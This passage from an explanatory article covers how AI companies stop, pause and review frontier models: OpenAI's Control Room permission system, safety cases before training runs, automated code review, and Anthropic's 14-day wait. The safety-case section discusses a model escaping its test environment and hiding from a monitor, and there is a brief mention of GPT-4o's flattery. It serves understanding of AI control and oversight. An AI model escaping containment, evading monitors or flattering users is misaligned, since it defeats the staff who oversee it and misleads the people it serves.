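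OpenAI has also made its models easier to stop. In its Control Room system, described in The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room*, the software that runs a model needs permission before it produces an answer. Staff or a monitoring model can withdraw that permission, and the model stops within 35 seconds. Frontier research models also stop if the system itself fails, so a fault doesn't leave them running unsupervised.

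Anthropic's pause is partial, since smaller research runs continue and will recover some of the lost time. But the company has moved dozens of engineers from expanding capabilities to safety and security work, and more than 100 other employees will follow. It has said it will extend the delay if it is dissatisfied with its progress in January. Because no incident prompted the delay, it is the clearest case of a company stopping before a failure, though Anthropic alone decides when the work is good enough.

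### A safety case before training

On September 28, during the second pause, OpenAI proposed requiring developers to prepare structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier RL run. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* says the documentation should ideally amount to a safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, about the risks of an activity, as used in aviation and nuclear power. The initial guidelines cover technical safeguards, operating practices and the investigation of misaligned behaviour.

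A safety case for a training run might claim that the model can't do serious harm outside its test environment. The developers would argue that the environment is secure, that a monitor would notice an escape, and that staff could stop the model in time. They would need evidence for each step, such as the results of attempted escapes, and a reviewer would look for the weakest step.

The reviewer would also need to check whether the safeguards could fail together. Suppose a model escapes in 1% of runs and the monitor misses 5% of escapes. If the two failures are independent, the chance of an unnoticed escape is 0.05% per run. But if any model able to escape can also hide from the monitor, that chance is 1%, twenty times as high. The weakness METR and Redwood found makes this a practical concern.

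The proposal would put a gate before each run, since nobody could review every weight update within it. But the run changes the model, so evidence gathered at the start may no longer hold halfway through, as with software that learns in flight. OpenAI calls safety cases for AI an "aspirational north star" and concedes that they can't yet match the rigour of those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings unexpected complexity.

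OpenAI has partly adopted the idea. According to The Insider, it now requires an approved safety justification for any research task in which a model acts as an agent. This approval is most useful when the approver can refuse it without harming their own project. In a November essay, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that US law require companies to assess risks before each training run and before internal use. UA.News reports that he also wants government agencies or licensed independent organisations to test models, and a regulator to have the power to ban the release of dangerous ones.

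### Automate the review or slow the development?

Human code review has become the bottleneck at Anthropic, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. The company calls this an example of Amdahl's law. If a share $s$ of the work becomes $k$ times as fast, the whole becomes faster by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{(1-s)+s/k}.$$

Suppose writing code takes 80% of the time and review takes 20%. If writing becomes eight times as fast, the whole process becomes only 3.3 times as fast, and review takes up two-thirds of the remaining time. Even if writing were instant, the process would be only five times as fast.

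Automating review is the obvious response for anyone who sees it mainly as a bottleneck. People can't read a billion decisions a month, and they miss faults in what they do read. Anthropic's automated reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai, according to a retrospective analysis relayed by Gaugr. Human engineers had missed all of them. OpenAI expects models to do most of its security work soon. It estimates that its new monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the activity monitored.

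The bug analysis is a good argument for adding an automated reviewer but a weak one for removing the human reviewer. It covers only bugs that people missed, so it can't show whether the software would catch the bugs that people now stop. A reviewer built from the same model that wrote the code may also miss the same bugs that model missed while writing. Planting known faults would test an automated reviewer just as it tests human reviewers.

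The opposing view is that human review provides the protection, so development should go no faster than people can check it. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, hopes for a voluntary slowdown and has called for mandatory safety rules. On November 30, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence, with safeguards in place before systems cross each threshold. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* summarises their argument that even a system designed to follow instructions could become hard to control if people no longer understood its decisions.

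The same day, Anthropic announced an experimental 14-day wait after it trains a model that advances the frontier. During that time, it will not use the model for research on making future models more capable. This puts a delay at the point where a fault could pass to a successor. Fourteen days would probably be enough to notice a fault like GPT-4o's flattery, which became obvious within days, but it would not have been enough to explain the goblins, which took OpenAI about four months. The wait helps only if people use it to test the model.

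Anthropic has argued that a pause by one company would only change who leads, and OpenAI says that its September pause hurt its competitive position. Both therefore want common rules, although such rules could also favour large companies that can afford to comply. Agreement looks difficult. President Trump has rejected new rules, Ghaffary reports, and Altman and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argued in September that companies would pace AI safely on their own. Releases have also continued despite the pauses. OpenAI postponed GPT-6.1 Astra to meet its safety criteria, but released two GPT-6.2 models on November 17, according to Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026).

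Cunningham and colleagues argued in September 2026 that the feedback from AI-assisted research to AI progress is still too weak for the matter to be urgent. CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, a report on an expert workshop held in July 2025, describes a related view, that AI is a mundane extension of existing research software. A simple model shows what is at stake. Suppose that AI makes research 10% faster, and that each gain leads to a further gain $r$ times as large. If $r$ is 0.3, the further gains are 3%, 0.9% and so on, and the total settles at

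$$\frac{10\%}{1-0.3}\approx 14\%.$$

If $r$ is 1 or more, the gains keep adding up until something else, such as a shortage of computing power, limits them.

The companies' figures don't show the value of $r$. The 26% share of work that Claude "leads" and the 3.1 agent-days per human day measure how much work AI does, not how much sooner the next model arrives. OpenAI expects overall progress to lag behind its activity figures because the tasks that are hardest to automate and the supply of computing power will limit it. The Decoder reports that Anthropic considers a stall unlikely because it sees no flattening in its trends, but those are also mostly trends in what models can do.

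Weak feedback would be a good reason not to rush into drastic limits, but review would still be necessary, because a faulty grader can damage the next model however long that model takes to build. In its criticism of Anthropic's February report, METR also warned that AI could greatly accelerate research well before it can do all of it, which matters to anyone waiting for full automation before they act.
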